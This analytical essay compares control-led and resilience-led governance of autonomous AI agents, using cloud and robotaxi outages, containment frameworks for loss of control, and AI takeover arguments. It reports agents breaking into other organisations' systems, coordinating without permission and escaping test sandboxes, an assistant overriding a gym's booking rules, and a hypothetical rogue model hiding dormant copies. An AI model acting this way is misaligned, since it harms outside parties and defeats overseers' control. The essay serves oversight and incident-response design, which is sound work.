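Under the loss calculation, if a failed restoration costs $500,000, stopping faster remains the better investment only while fewer than 4% of restorations fail. The company would need 74 successful restorations in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 4%. An automated test every night could reach that number in eleven weeks, but repeating the same easy restoration 74 times would provide little evidence that an unfamiliar one would succeed.

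## Can a failure outgrow one organisation?

Even 74 successful restorations in a row would say little about whether the company could recover during a cloud outage if its cloud provider was working normally every time. A recovery plan sets out what one organisation will do with its own staff and suppliers. Those suppliers may fail at the same time as the organisation, or the plan may work while people outside the organisation are still being harmed. Some researchers also fear a failure after which nobody could regain control of an AI system.

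### A fault at a shared supplier

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents servers, storage and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable. According to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), the AWS outage lasted more than 15 hours and affected Slack, Atlassian, Snapchat and others.

The cause was a flaw in a system that AWS had duplicated for safety. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three independent copies of one program updated this entry, so that updates would continue if a copy failed. One copy fell far behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list while it was in use. This left DynamoDB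 with no address, and none of the three copies could repair the entry. Sagan had warned that backups can create hidden weaknesses like this one.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. Most of the remaining recovery took almost another 12 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them, and when it tried to reconnect to them all at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to work one out during the outage.

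Some of the fallbacks made things worse. Automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which left some applications with too little capacity until engineers turned off the automatic response. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. One kind of login to AWS's data warehouse stopped working worldwide because it depended on a service in Virginia.

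Suppose the database company had kept its customer records, its backup and its call-centre software in that region. The backup would have been intact but out of reach. Customers who rang to complain might have heard a busy tone, because AWS's call-centre service failed too. If the company had planned to recover by starting new servers, most attempts would have failed until mid-morning. Servers already running stayed healthy, and AWS customers with live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. A spare already running elsewhere is therefore more useful than a plan to start one, but the company has to pay for it all year.

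AI models can create the same dependence. When many applications rely on one model, a single weakness exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The earlier calculation for safeguards that share a blind spot applies between companies as well as within one. If a supplier's update gives the merging agent a bad rule, all of that supplier's customers will need help at the same time.

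### When every car stops at once

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that failures most often spread to other infrastructure from electricity and computing. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E cut electricity to about 30% of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

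Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power cut. But so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

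Stopping to ask an operator for help is sensible for one car, but when many cars do it at once, some have to wait. In December, more than 1,500 cars were immobile for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. If all 70 had been on duty in December and each request took 30 seconds, answering one request from each of the 1,500 cars would have taken nearly 11 minutes. By then the first cars would have reached another dark junction. Some stalled cars also blocked others, so operators may have needed to move them in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that coordinating cars in this way is difficult for a system that treats each one as independent.

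At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and that one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, so the same surge delayed both reporting stuck cars and moving them.

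Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company became more resilient by asking people for confirmation less often. The thousands of successful crossings suggest this was reasonable, but if the information is wrong, the whole fleet may make the same mistake.

Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock again on the Fourth of July, and Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). On 18 November 2026 Waymo suspended its service during a storm (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026), though its cars still caused some traffic backups in that week's flooding. Five days later the company paused all its San Francisco service before the next storms arrived, according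 to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). Pausing early keeps the cars from blocking roads, but a company can do this only when somebody can forecast the danger, which is not possible with substation fires.

The database company should also test its pause button on all thirty agents at once. If each agent stops while it has a batch of records locked, the call centre could lose access to much of the database.

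### Losses outside the plan

Waymo recovered by parking its cars and returning them to depots in waves. This did not help a patient who had already waited an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance. A bank that sets an impact tolerance at least has to consider its own customers, but neither the patient nor the fire department had any say in how long a stalled taxi could block a street. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it had to rebuild its systems after someone else's test.

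City officials complained that stalled cars turn first responders into "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. At the March hearing, though, its representatives would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. The city can hardly prepare for the next power cut without that information. The dispatcher waited 53 minutes, but since July 2026 California law has required operators of driverless cars to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

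Outsiders benefit from driverless cars too. Waymo says its vehicles have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If so, they may prevent more harm in a year than they caused on 20 December. But a crash rate averaged over ordinary days is little help in judging a fleet that fails during an emergency, when delays to ambulances and fire engines matter most. Short's objection to Wildavsky also applies, because the people who avoid a crash may not be the people who wait for an ambulance.

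Stalled taxis are at least easy to see. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that transport companies have a strong reason to be safe because people can usually trace an accident to the product. The harm done by social media is much harder to attribute, and so is harm done by the database agent. If the agent sends a wrongly merged record to a credit agency, someone may be refused a loan and never learn why. The company cannot wait for complaints to reveal such harm. It needs to know who received its data so that it can correct their copies as well as its own.

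### When nobody can regain control

Gruetzemacher is concerned with much larger failures than these. His framework uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a plan for responding if control can still be regained, but if it can't, only what they do beforehand can help.

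Gruetzemacher further divides the extremely damaging cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, no system intends to escape control. Agents from many companies might react to one another faster than people can follow, or institutions might come to depend on AI so heavily that they can't agree to switch it off. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and can be reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading in a falling stock market. In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it. Those people would need to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

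| Class | Scale of containment | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches and limits on agents' speed | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by national regulators | Cutting off networks and computing power, with help from other countries |
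| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

OpenAI's July incident would be Class 0 at most, since the two companies ended it without wider restrictions. Its column is harder to determine. The agents' narrow goal makes it look accidental, but OpenAI's hasty restart showed that a circuit breaker designed for a quick reset would have been the wrong tool. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart during an incident, and he leaves detection out of the framework. These gaps are serious because choosing a response depends on detecting an incident and identifying its kind. He also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. That is usually right for software, but Waymo's cars show that stopping is not always safe.

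Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore use a class of containment only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the containment would do. Suppose a shutdown costs $30 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the threat is real. It is worth ordering if the threat is at least 30% likely to be real. If better preparation cuts the cost to $10 billion, a 10% likelihood is enough. Leaders could then act earlier and on weaker evidence, but at that threshold nine out of ten shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary.

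He asks for two kinds of resilience, the first of which keeps containment possible. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission enforced by the hardware, and power plants could keep a physical off switch that no hacker can bypass. The idea comes from researchers at RAND, who argue that people need not outwit a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. Such measures might make containment extremely costly rather than impossible. Leveson would probably call them control, because they are constraints that engineers put in place before anything goes wrong.

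The other kind helps society survive the disruption that containment causes, with reserves of food and medicine and backup power. It also depends on ordinary companies, because if they have all dismissed the clerks who could do the agents' work, a government cannot order the agents off for a week without stopping much of the economy. So the database company's monthly day of manual merging has a small public benefit, which its managers have no financial reason to count.

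Much of this is untested. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might hide dormant copies on people's devices and restart when restrictions ended. The only sure remedy he offers is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. He describes resilience as politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of food reserves, but hardware locks on every robot would be harder to win support for. He also accepts that many such measures would have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide.

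### Adapt to AI or restrict it?

People disagree about whether society should rely on resilience more generally. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between changing which AI capabilities exist or who can use them, and adapting the rest of society to reduce the harm those capabilities do. Adaptation can work at three points. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting in this way.

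There are several arguments against depending on restrictions alone. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, regulators would have to supervise ever smaller developers. People can also remove or evade a model's safeguards, and restrictions that hinder bioterrorists may also hinder medical researchers. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares the problem to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 with changes in seatbelts, speed limits and attitudes to drink-driving, although the number of vehicles kept growing.

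The comparison also shows the weakness of adaptation, since many people died while society was learning. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be irreversible, so they present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Their example of losing control to AI decision-makers shows why restrictions are also needed. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, but this assumes that the agencies would still have the power to remove them.

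In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that restrictions on nuclear weapons were enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A policy that relies on one barrier will do the most damage when that barrier fails. They would rather strengthen defences for hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They suggest that governments neglect this work because it needs many agencies to cooperate, whereas a single executive order can restrict a company.

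Their case is strongest on misuse, the main subject of the newer essay. An attacker who uses AI to write malware still has to get past someone's defences. They regard catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system itself acts against people's intentions on a vast scale, as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that a system that took orders dangerously literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They also concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

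### A failure with no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that there would be time to change course. Their book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. On the book's website, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity, though the book's title is not meant to express complete certainty.

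Adler explains in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people could learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight learned to control a plane, and would like humanity to build one eventually. But they warn that the first serious error may leave nobody to try again. This directly challenges Wildavsky, whose case for resilience depends on surviving one's mistakes.

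Suppose engineers' safety fixes carry over to the next, more capable model nine times out of ten. That would be a good record for the merging agent, because a failure means only a morning's work on the backups. If people could never stop the next model, the same record would mean a one in ten chance of losing everything. Two people could therefore agree on every figure for today's models and still disagree about resilience, because they disagree about whether such a model is coming.

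The two sides also differ over whether small failures will give fair warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous tendencies to show up early, and treat deception by a model as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that lessons that work on weaker systems will fail on the first one strong enough to escape. Defence is also disputed. Gruetzemacher believes physical constraints could hold even against a superintelligence, and names Yudkowsky and Soares as examples of people who assume such an incident would be unmanageable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats Yudkowsky and Soares's case as unproven, which seems fair, but the opposite case also rests on a forecast about systems that nobody has tested.

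The OpenAI incident partly supports each side. People stopped the agents and OpenAI changed its training, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. They had also written that a system willing to break the law to finish an errand would face immediate shutdown and redesign, but OpenAI's test continued for weeks after the first warnings.

### What evidence would change their minds

The most useful evidence would come from the transition from one generation of models to the next. Before testing a more capable model, its developer could publish which monitors, training fixes and containment measures it expects to keep working, and let outsiders check. If the predictions hold even after large jumps in capability, Yudkowsky and Soares should be less confident that the decisive failure will be unlike all the earlier ones. If the measures fail more often as the jumps get larger, or if a model behaves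 well until it has gained more access and then acts against its operators, Narayanan and Kapoor should take misalignment more seriously.

Ten consecutive successful generations of models would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, and Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that none of the ten models was able to take over. They would have more reason to change their minds if researchers built the physical constraints that Gruetzemacher describes, and if the strongest available models, working with skilled human attackers, repeatedly failed to get past them.

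Narayanan and Kapoor recommend watching how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential work, because regulators may not be able to intervene in time if adoption is very fast. Their argument against restrictions would also weaken if the best closed models pulled years ahead of the open ones, or if governments showed they could verify an international limit on training. If open models keep catching up within months, even someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fears will have to explain how a ban could last.

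## What the choice means for roles, authority and procedures

A company that uses autonomous agents has to decide who may grant them permissions, who monitors them, who may stop them, who approves a restart and who is accountable for any harm. It has to make these decisions now, though evidence that settles disagreements about superintelligence may be years away. Control-led and resilience-led organisations would use many of the same tools but assign these roles to different people.

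### Granting permissions

In a control-led company, only the operations director could grant or widen the agent's permissions. In a resilience-led company, once the database team had shown that it could repair damage caused by the agent, it could widen those permissions itself, up to a limit set by senior managers.

Central approval achieves little if people can bypass it. Larsen (2026), in *The illusion of control*, recalls a security chief who thought his company had about a thousand agents running and was no longer sure what they all touched. Under local approval, each team sees only its own agent and may not realise that another team's agent can change the same records. Companies using either approach therefore need a single register that lists every agent, its permissions, who owns those permissions and when they expire.

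Zhu separates what an agent can access from the changes it can authorise, and divides agents into three groups on that basis. Operators do the work with narrow, temporary access. Reviewers can approve important changes, but only in the case they are reviewing. Supervisors can see a great deal but change very little. The same division would suit people. A clerk who approves merges should not be able to widen the agent's permissions, and the night technician should be able to see and pause every agent but not give any of them new powers. Zhu has tried the design only in a prototype and small tests, so its benefits are still mostly theoretical.

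### Watching the agents

A control-led company would have a separate team watch for breaches of the agent's limits, so that nobody under pressure to finish the work also judges the agent's behaviour. A resilience-led company would also have clerks and technicians watch, because they may notice odd results that break no rule.

People who notice a problem also need to know whom to tell. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in May, but the people who led the July response did not know about it. Searching old records later is a poor substitute for reporting a problem when someone sees it. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed some transcripts of tests in which models had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident among them, by then seven months old. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read.

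The people who monitor a system also need authority to dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, so those environments stayed in use too long. A control-led company might require a second signature before anyone closes a serious alert. A resilience-led company might let the person on shift close it, then have colleagues re-examine a sample of closed alerts every week.

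### Stopping and restarting

Advocates of control would write most of the stopping rules in advance and have a program enforce them. Advocates of resilience would also let anyone on shift stop the agent for a reason not in the rules. Most companies should do both. If an unnecessary stop costs $500 in delayed work and a missed incident costs $50,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1%. The threshold is different for systems like Waymo's taxis, where stopping can itself do harm.

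Restarting an agent deserves more caution than stopping it. A company that favours control would repeat the hazard analysis and require approval from someone outside the team. One that favours resilience would restart one agent on one region's records and be ready to stop it again. Here, too, the company can do both. It could let one person stop an agent but require two to restart it: an engineer who can explain what went wrong and a manager who does not depend on the agent's output.

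The Cloud Security Alliance recommends separate targets for restoring a service and for restoring confidence in its decisions. It does not count a system as recovered until someone has validated its behaviour. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have met only the first target.

Organisations also need to agree when a problem is serious enough to escalate. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among developers. OpenAI is now writing such thresholds for its staff.

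### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a plan for responding to misbehaviour by its models. The process starts with monitoring software, which OpenAI wants to extend to every workload in which a model can use tools. By late August, OpenAI had some of the procedures that follow an alert in place and was still developing others.

| Part of the plan | What happens | Status in August 2026 |
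|---|---|---|
| Notification | The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light | In place |
| Round-the-clock paging | The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment | In place |
| Pause | If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity | In place |
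| Automatic termination | Software ends a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short period | Under development |
| Severity triggers | A written scale sets out which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond to each | Under development |
| Decision rights | OpenAI specifies who makes the most important decisions during an incident | Still to be clarified |

The most important change is to the burden of proof. Under the new rule, staff need a conclusive reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they could let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. They had traced that day's alert to real activity by the agents, so they could hardly have called it false. Someone might still argue that an alert about strange network traffic is a false alarm because such traffic is normal in a hacking test, and OpenAI would do well to rule out that reading.

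OpenAI gives three examples of behaviour that might trigger an escalation: trying to get past a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, and getting round another company's security. The second would have covered the message board in May. The response would depend on the severity. For problems that appear during training, OpenAI plans thresholds for containing the model immediately, fixing the problem while training continues, or fixing it before the next run.

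Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own report, it is left to staff. The difference matters because the automatic termination under development would apply only when staff fail to answer. It would not help when someone answers promptly but makes the wrong decision, which is roughly what happened in June.

The time limits are also too long for fast agents. If notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the activity continues for an hour after it is first noticed, long enough for the merging agent to delete 3,600 accounts. OpenAI's limits are much shorter than its delays in July, but a company with a faster-moving hazard should not copy them.

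OpenAI intends to assign authority to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose containment, tell affected parties and approve restoration. This is a good list, and it includes the restart, which went wrong in July. The published plan does not name the roles that will hold these powers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team whose test was stopped will be able to approve its own restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. Neither arrangement settles who makes urgent decisions outside working hours.

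### Anthropic stops the task first

Anthropic changed its procedures in the same month, after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Fortune reports that Anthropic described its monitoring tool as similar to OpenAI's, but it acts in a different order. When the tool detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person.

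Software should stop a single task, and people should then decide whether to stop everything else like it. A developer runs the same tests thousands of times, so ending one unnecessarily does little harm. Pausing a whole training run can waste weeks of expensive computing, which is a reason to involve people first.

Anthropic has also published more about how it restarts training. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments had to wait for human review and others for a better monitor. In an earlier freeze, which began in April and lasted about a month, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and required each to pass a new certification before returning to training. OpenAI could use similar conditions for approving restoration.

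Anthropic's public plans have gaps too. According to ZURB, the outside group Guidelight scored Anthropic and Meta lowest on their published plans for responding to a rogue model. A company may have a better plan than the one it publishes, but people its models might harm cannot use an unpublished plan to prepare.

### Who answers for harm

In a control-led company, the person who granted a permission answers for what the agent does with it. This gives managers a strong reason to read what they sign, although it may also make them hide mistakes. A resilience-led company would keep its reviews blameless and hold senior managers responsible for whether customers get their accounts back, but this can leave customers feeling that nobody has answered for the mistake. A company can avoid much of this conflict by naming one executive who answers to customers for each agent, and by promising not to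 punish technicians who report their own mistakes.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent harms someone outside the company. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a person asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The customer who lost the place could reasonably complain to the user, the assistant's developer or the gym, and each could blame the others.

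A company may not know whom its agent has affected. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler discusses an incident in which one of Anthropic's models put harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen computer systems downloaded the code during routine operation, although the model had no information about them. A list of the systems an agent can reach would not have included them.

Reid and colleagues explain why the available remedies depend on the setting. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can stop any of them. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can control only its own agents. On the open internet there may be no central authority. If the database company's agent exchanges records with a credit agency's agent, the two organisations' contract should therefore name a person on each side who can halt the exchange and the party that pays to correct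 the records.

Answering for harm also means explaining it. The Decoder reports that METR, which helped investigate OpenAI's incident, has urged companies to accept independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. Investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. METR had documented 44 incidents at four leading developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The developers cooperated voluntarily, so a company with more to hide could presumably have declined.

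### A design for a coding agent

Suppose the database company employs 300 people, including 40 software engineers, and gives them a coding agent. The agent writes and tests code, releases changes to the company's website and sometimes works on live data. The company's managers could sort the agent's actions by how easily people can reverse them, and set different rules for each class.

| Class of action | Approval | Monitoring | Who can stop it | Recovery limit | Drill |
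|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private: editing and testing code in an isolated copy | None | An automated reviewer checks each command and keeps a log | Any engineer | 10 minutes to discard the copy and start again | Every three months, an engineer deletes a copy during a task and times the fresh start |
| Shared: adding to the company's main code, releasing a change to the website | One engineer approves the whole change | Automatic tests, then a release to 5% of customers before the rest | Any engineer, or software if errors double | 15 minutes to return to the earlier version | Every month, two engineers reverse a real release during working hours |
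| Hard to reverse: deleting stored files, changing the live database | An engineer who did not set the task checks a preview, and deletions wait 48 hours before becoming final | Each request alerts the engineer on call | The engineer on call, or a gatekeeper program if nobody answers within five minutes | Four hours, with no more than 15 minutes of data lost | Every three months, staff restore the data without advance warning |
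| Irreversible: emailing customers, publishing data, making payments, deleting backups | The agent can only write a proposal, and a named manager decides whether a person should carry it out | Any attempt by the agent raises an alarm | The gatekeeper, which blocks the action and pauses the agent | No recovery is possible, so staff must tell the people affected within 24 hours | Twice a year, staff check that the block works and rehearse telling customers |

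The gatekeeper has to check what a command affects, because the same command can belong to different classes. Deleting a folder is harmless in a private copy but harmful if the folder holds customer invoices in live storage. The gatekeeper should treat any command it does not recognise as irreversible until an engineer has classified it.

The approval rules are close to official advice. In joint guidance reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for human approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as when an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. The design adds a 48-hour delay to deletions because approval alone is unreliable.

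Sorting the actions also makes approval manageable. Suppose the agent takes 3,000 actions a day, of which 2,900 are private, 90 are shared, nine are hard to reverse and one is irreversible. Approving every action at a minute each would take engineers 50 hours a day. Each of the 40 engineers would face 75 requests, more than enough to cause the loss of attention that Anthropic saw in its testers. Under the design, engineers review only the 99 shared and hard-to-reverse actions, or two or three each. Even at ten minutes for each shared action and 20 for each that is hard to reverse, this takes 18 hours in total, or 27 minutes per engineer.

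Night cover is difficult for a company of this size. OpenAI can page specialists at any hour, but at this company eight trained engineers would each have to be on call one week in eight. The company could reduce the burden by limiting the agent to private actions outside working hours, so that it could write code all night but releases and deletions would wait until morning. The engineer on call would still have to deal with problems caused by the previous day's changes.

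Suppose that one night the agent, which has instructions to free up storage, tries to delete 14,000 customer invoices because it has judged the files to be old. The gatekeeper holds the request until morning, when an engineer sees a preview of the files and should refuse. If the engineer approves it by mistake, the invoices stay recoverable for another 48 hours, and a finance clerk may notice in that time that they are missing. After that, staff would need a backup that the agent's login cannot reach. The clerk is much less likely to notice over a weekend, so the company might set the recovery period at two working days instead.

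The drills would take only 112 hours of staff time a year, or 14 working days, which is about a third of a day for each of the company's 40 engineers. This assumes that the quarterly fresh start takes one engineer an hour, the monthly reversal takes two people an hour each, each data restoration takes three people five hours, and each rehearsal for irreversible actions takes six people two hours.

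A control-led company would change some of these settings. It might treat every website release as hard to reverse, because a release could show customers each other's details before anyone withdrew it. A resilience-led company might let the agent release changes to 5% of customers without approval if the last six monthly drills had all succeeded. Both companies could use the same table and argue about individual cells, which is easier than arguing about control and resilience in general.

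### Do organisations test their recovery?

A plan like this is useful only if the company keeps the means to carry it out. Most available evidence comes from surveys paid for by companies that sell recovery products.

Keepit's *New survey highlights gap between perceived AI readiness and tested disaster recovery* (2026) reports that 94% of 301 IT decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. Keepit, which sells backups for cloud software, sponsored the survey, and the media and marketing company Foundry conducted it in November and December 2025.

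The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. Testing every three months is still regular testing, and in Larsen's account of the same survey only 1% of respondents rarely or never tested their plans. Larsen is Keepit's head of information security, so he had no obvious reason to play down the problem. The 94% is also doubtful, because 52% of respondents had doubts about whether their plans covered agents, so at least 46% must have expressed both confidence and doubt. Keepit found that respondents rated their readiness for such incidents at an average of only 3.16 out of five.

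Other findings are more worrying. Only 41% of respondents had significantly changed their approach to recovery because of AI, and nearly half were highly concerned about unclear ownership or accountability. Keepit's separate data report found that companies tested recovery of their login systems only a quarter as often as recovery of everyday office software. If the login system fails, the technician may not be able to reach the button that stops the agent. Campus Technology's *Survey* reports that major outages in 2024 and 2025 did not prompt Keepit's users to check their backups more often.

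Rubrik, another company that sells data recovery, supported a larger study by Economist Enterprise. Enterprise DNA reports that the study covered 804 senior decision-makers and that 98% of their organisations had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. A figure that high suggests a broad definition of "disruptive". According to a release carried by AAP, apparently about the same study, only 30% of organisations had robust, tested ways to undo harmful actions by agents.

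*Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) describes a smaller study that covered rehearsals more directly. theCUBE Research, which belongs to the same media group as the site that published the article, did the interviews and survey work. Of 25 technology and security leaders, 19 had agents in live use, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Yet only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done. With only 25 people, the percentages mean little, but the pattern is plausible because adding an approval step is easier than rehearsing its failure.

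Keepit's sample came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and Rubrik's from those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A company of 300 people can't learn much about its peers from either. It would learn more by asking its own engineers when they last restored a database and how long it took.

### Skills and spare staff

Backups also need people who know how to use them. The consultancy KPMG observes that developers are becoming managers of systems that now do the coding and testing. If Bainbridge's argument about plant operators also applies to developers, they will lose practice in the work they must take over during an emergency, but KPMG offers no measurements of this.

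The nearest evidence comes from Immersive, which sells cybersecurity training. Security Informed reports that experienced staff scored about 80% in exercises based on familiar attacks, but did worse than newcomers or fell behind when the attacks were new or used AI. Senior staff's participation in the AI exercises fell by 14% in a year. This suggests that experience can be a poor guide to unfamiliar incidents, and that the people who most need practice may be getting less of it. It does not show that working with agents caused anyone's skills to decline.

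There is even less evidence about cuts to spare staff. A company could measure them itself by counting the people who can do an agent's work by hand before the agent arrives and again a year later. In an emergency, a large company can move people from other jobs if its leaders accept the delay to that other work. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. But the database company could not replace four of its five trained clerks overnight if it had dismissed them.

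### Does resilience excuse careless deployment?

Critics of resilience worry that managers will launch agents sooner if they believe engineers can repair whatever goes wrong. They have some reason to worry, because the AI company TinyFish summarises the joint guidance as telling companies to "design for recovery, not correctness", even though the guidance also asks for strict permissions and human oversight. Also, if everyone's job is to cope with surprises, nobody may feel responsible for launching an agent that causes many of them.

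Defenders can reply that a company should make tested recovery a condition of deployment. The coding agent's design would bar it from changing live data until staff had restored that data within four hours in a drill. The permission would expire after three months unless staff repeated the drill. Preparing for failure would then slow the launch, because even a manager in a hurry would have to wait for it. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the joint guidance similarly, with agents starting on low-risk tasks and gaining autonomy only as security controls mature.

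The condition also makes responsibility clearer if the company assigns each step to a different person. AIUC, which insures AI systems, has proposed that the owner of a high-risk system present the evidence for using it, and that a separate group challenge the tests and their limits before the final decision. In the database company, the head of engineering could request the permission, an engineer from another team could choose the drill, and the operations director could sign. If the head of engineering also chose the drill, they could pick an easy restoration and present it as proof.

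This reply is convincing for harm that people can repair, as long as the company enforces the condition, but competition makes that difficult. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause model development unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Pausing model development is far more costly than pausing a coding agent, but a sales director who says that a rival already lets its agent change live data is making the same argument. The condition would be harder to waive if an insurer or a large customer required proof of the latest drill.

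Even a strictly enforced condition covers only the work it is applied to. The engineers Anthropic moved in the spring could not return to their old jobs until their teams had met strict criteria, and most teams had met them by early summer. But in this programme Anthropic had overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on its models, and the incidents it reported in July happened during those tests.
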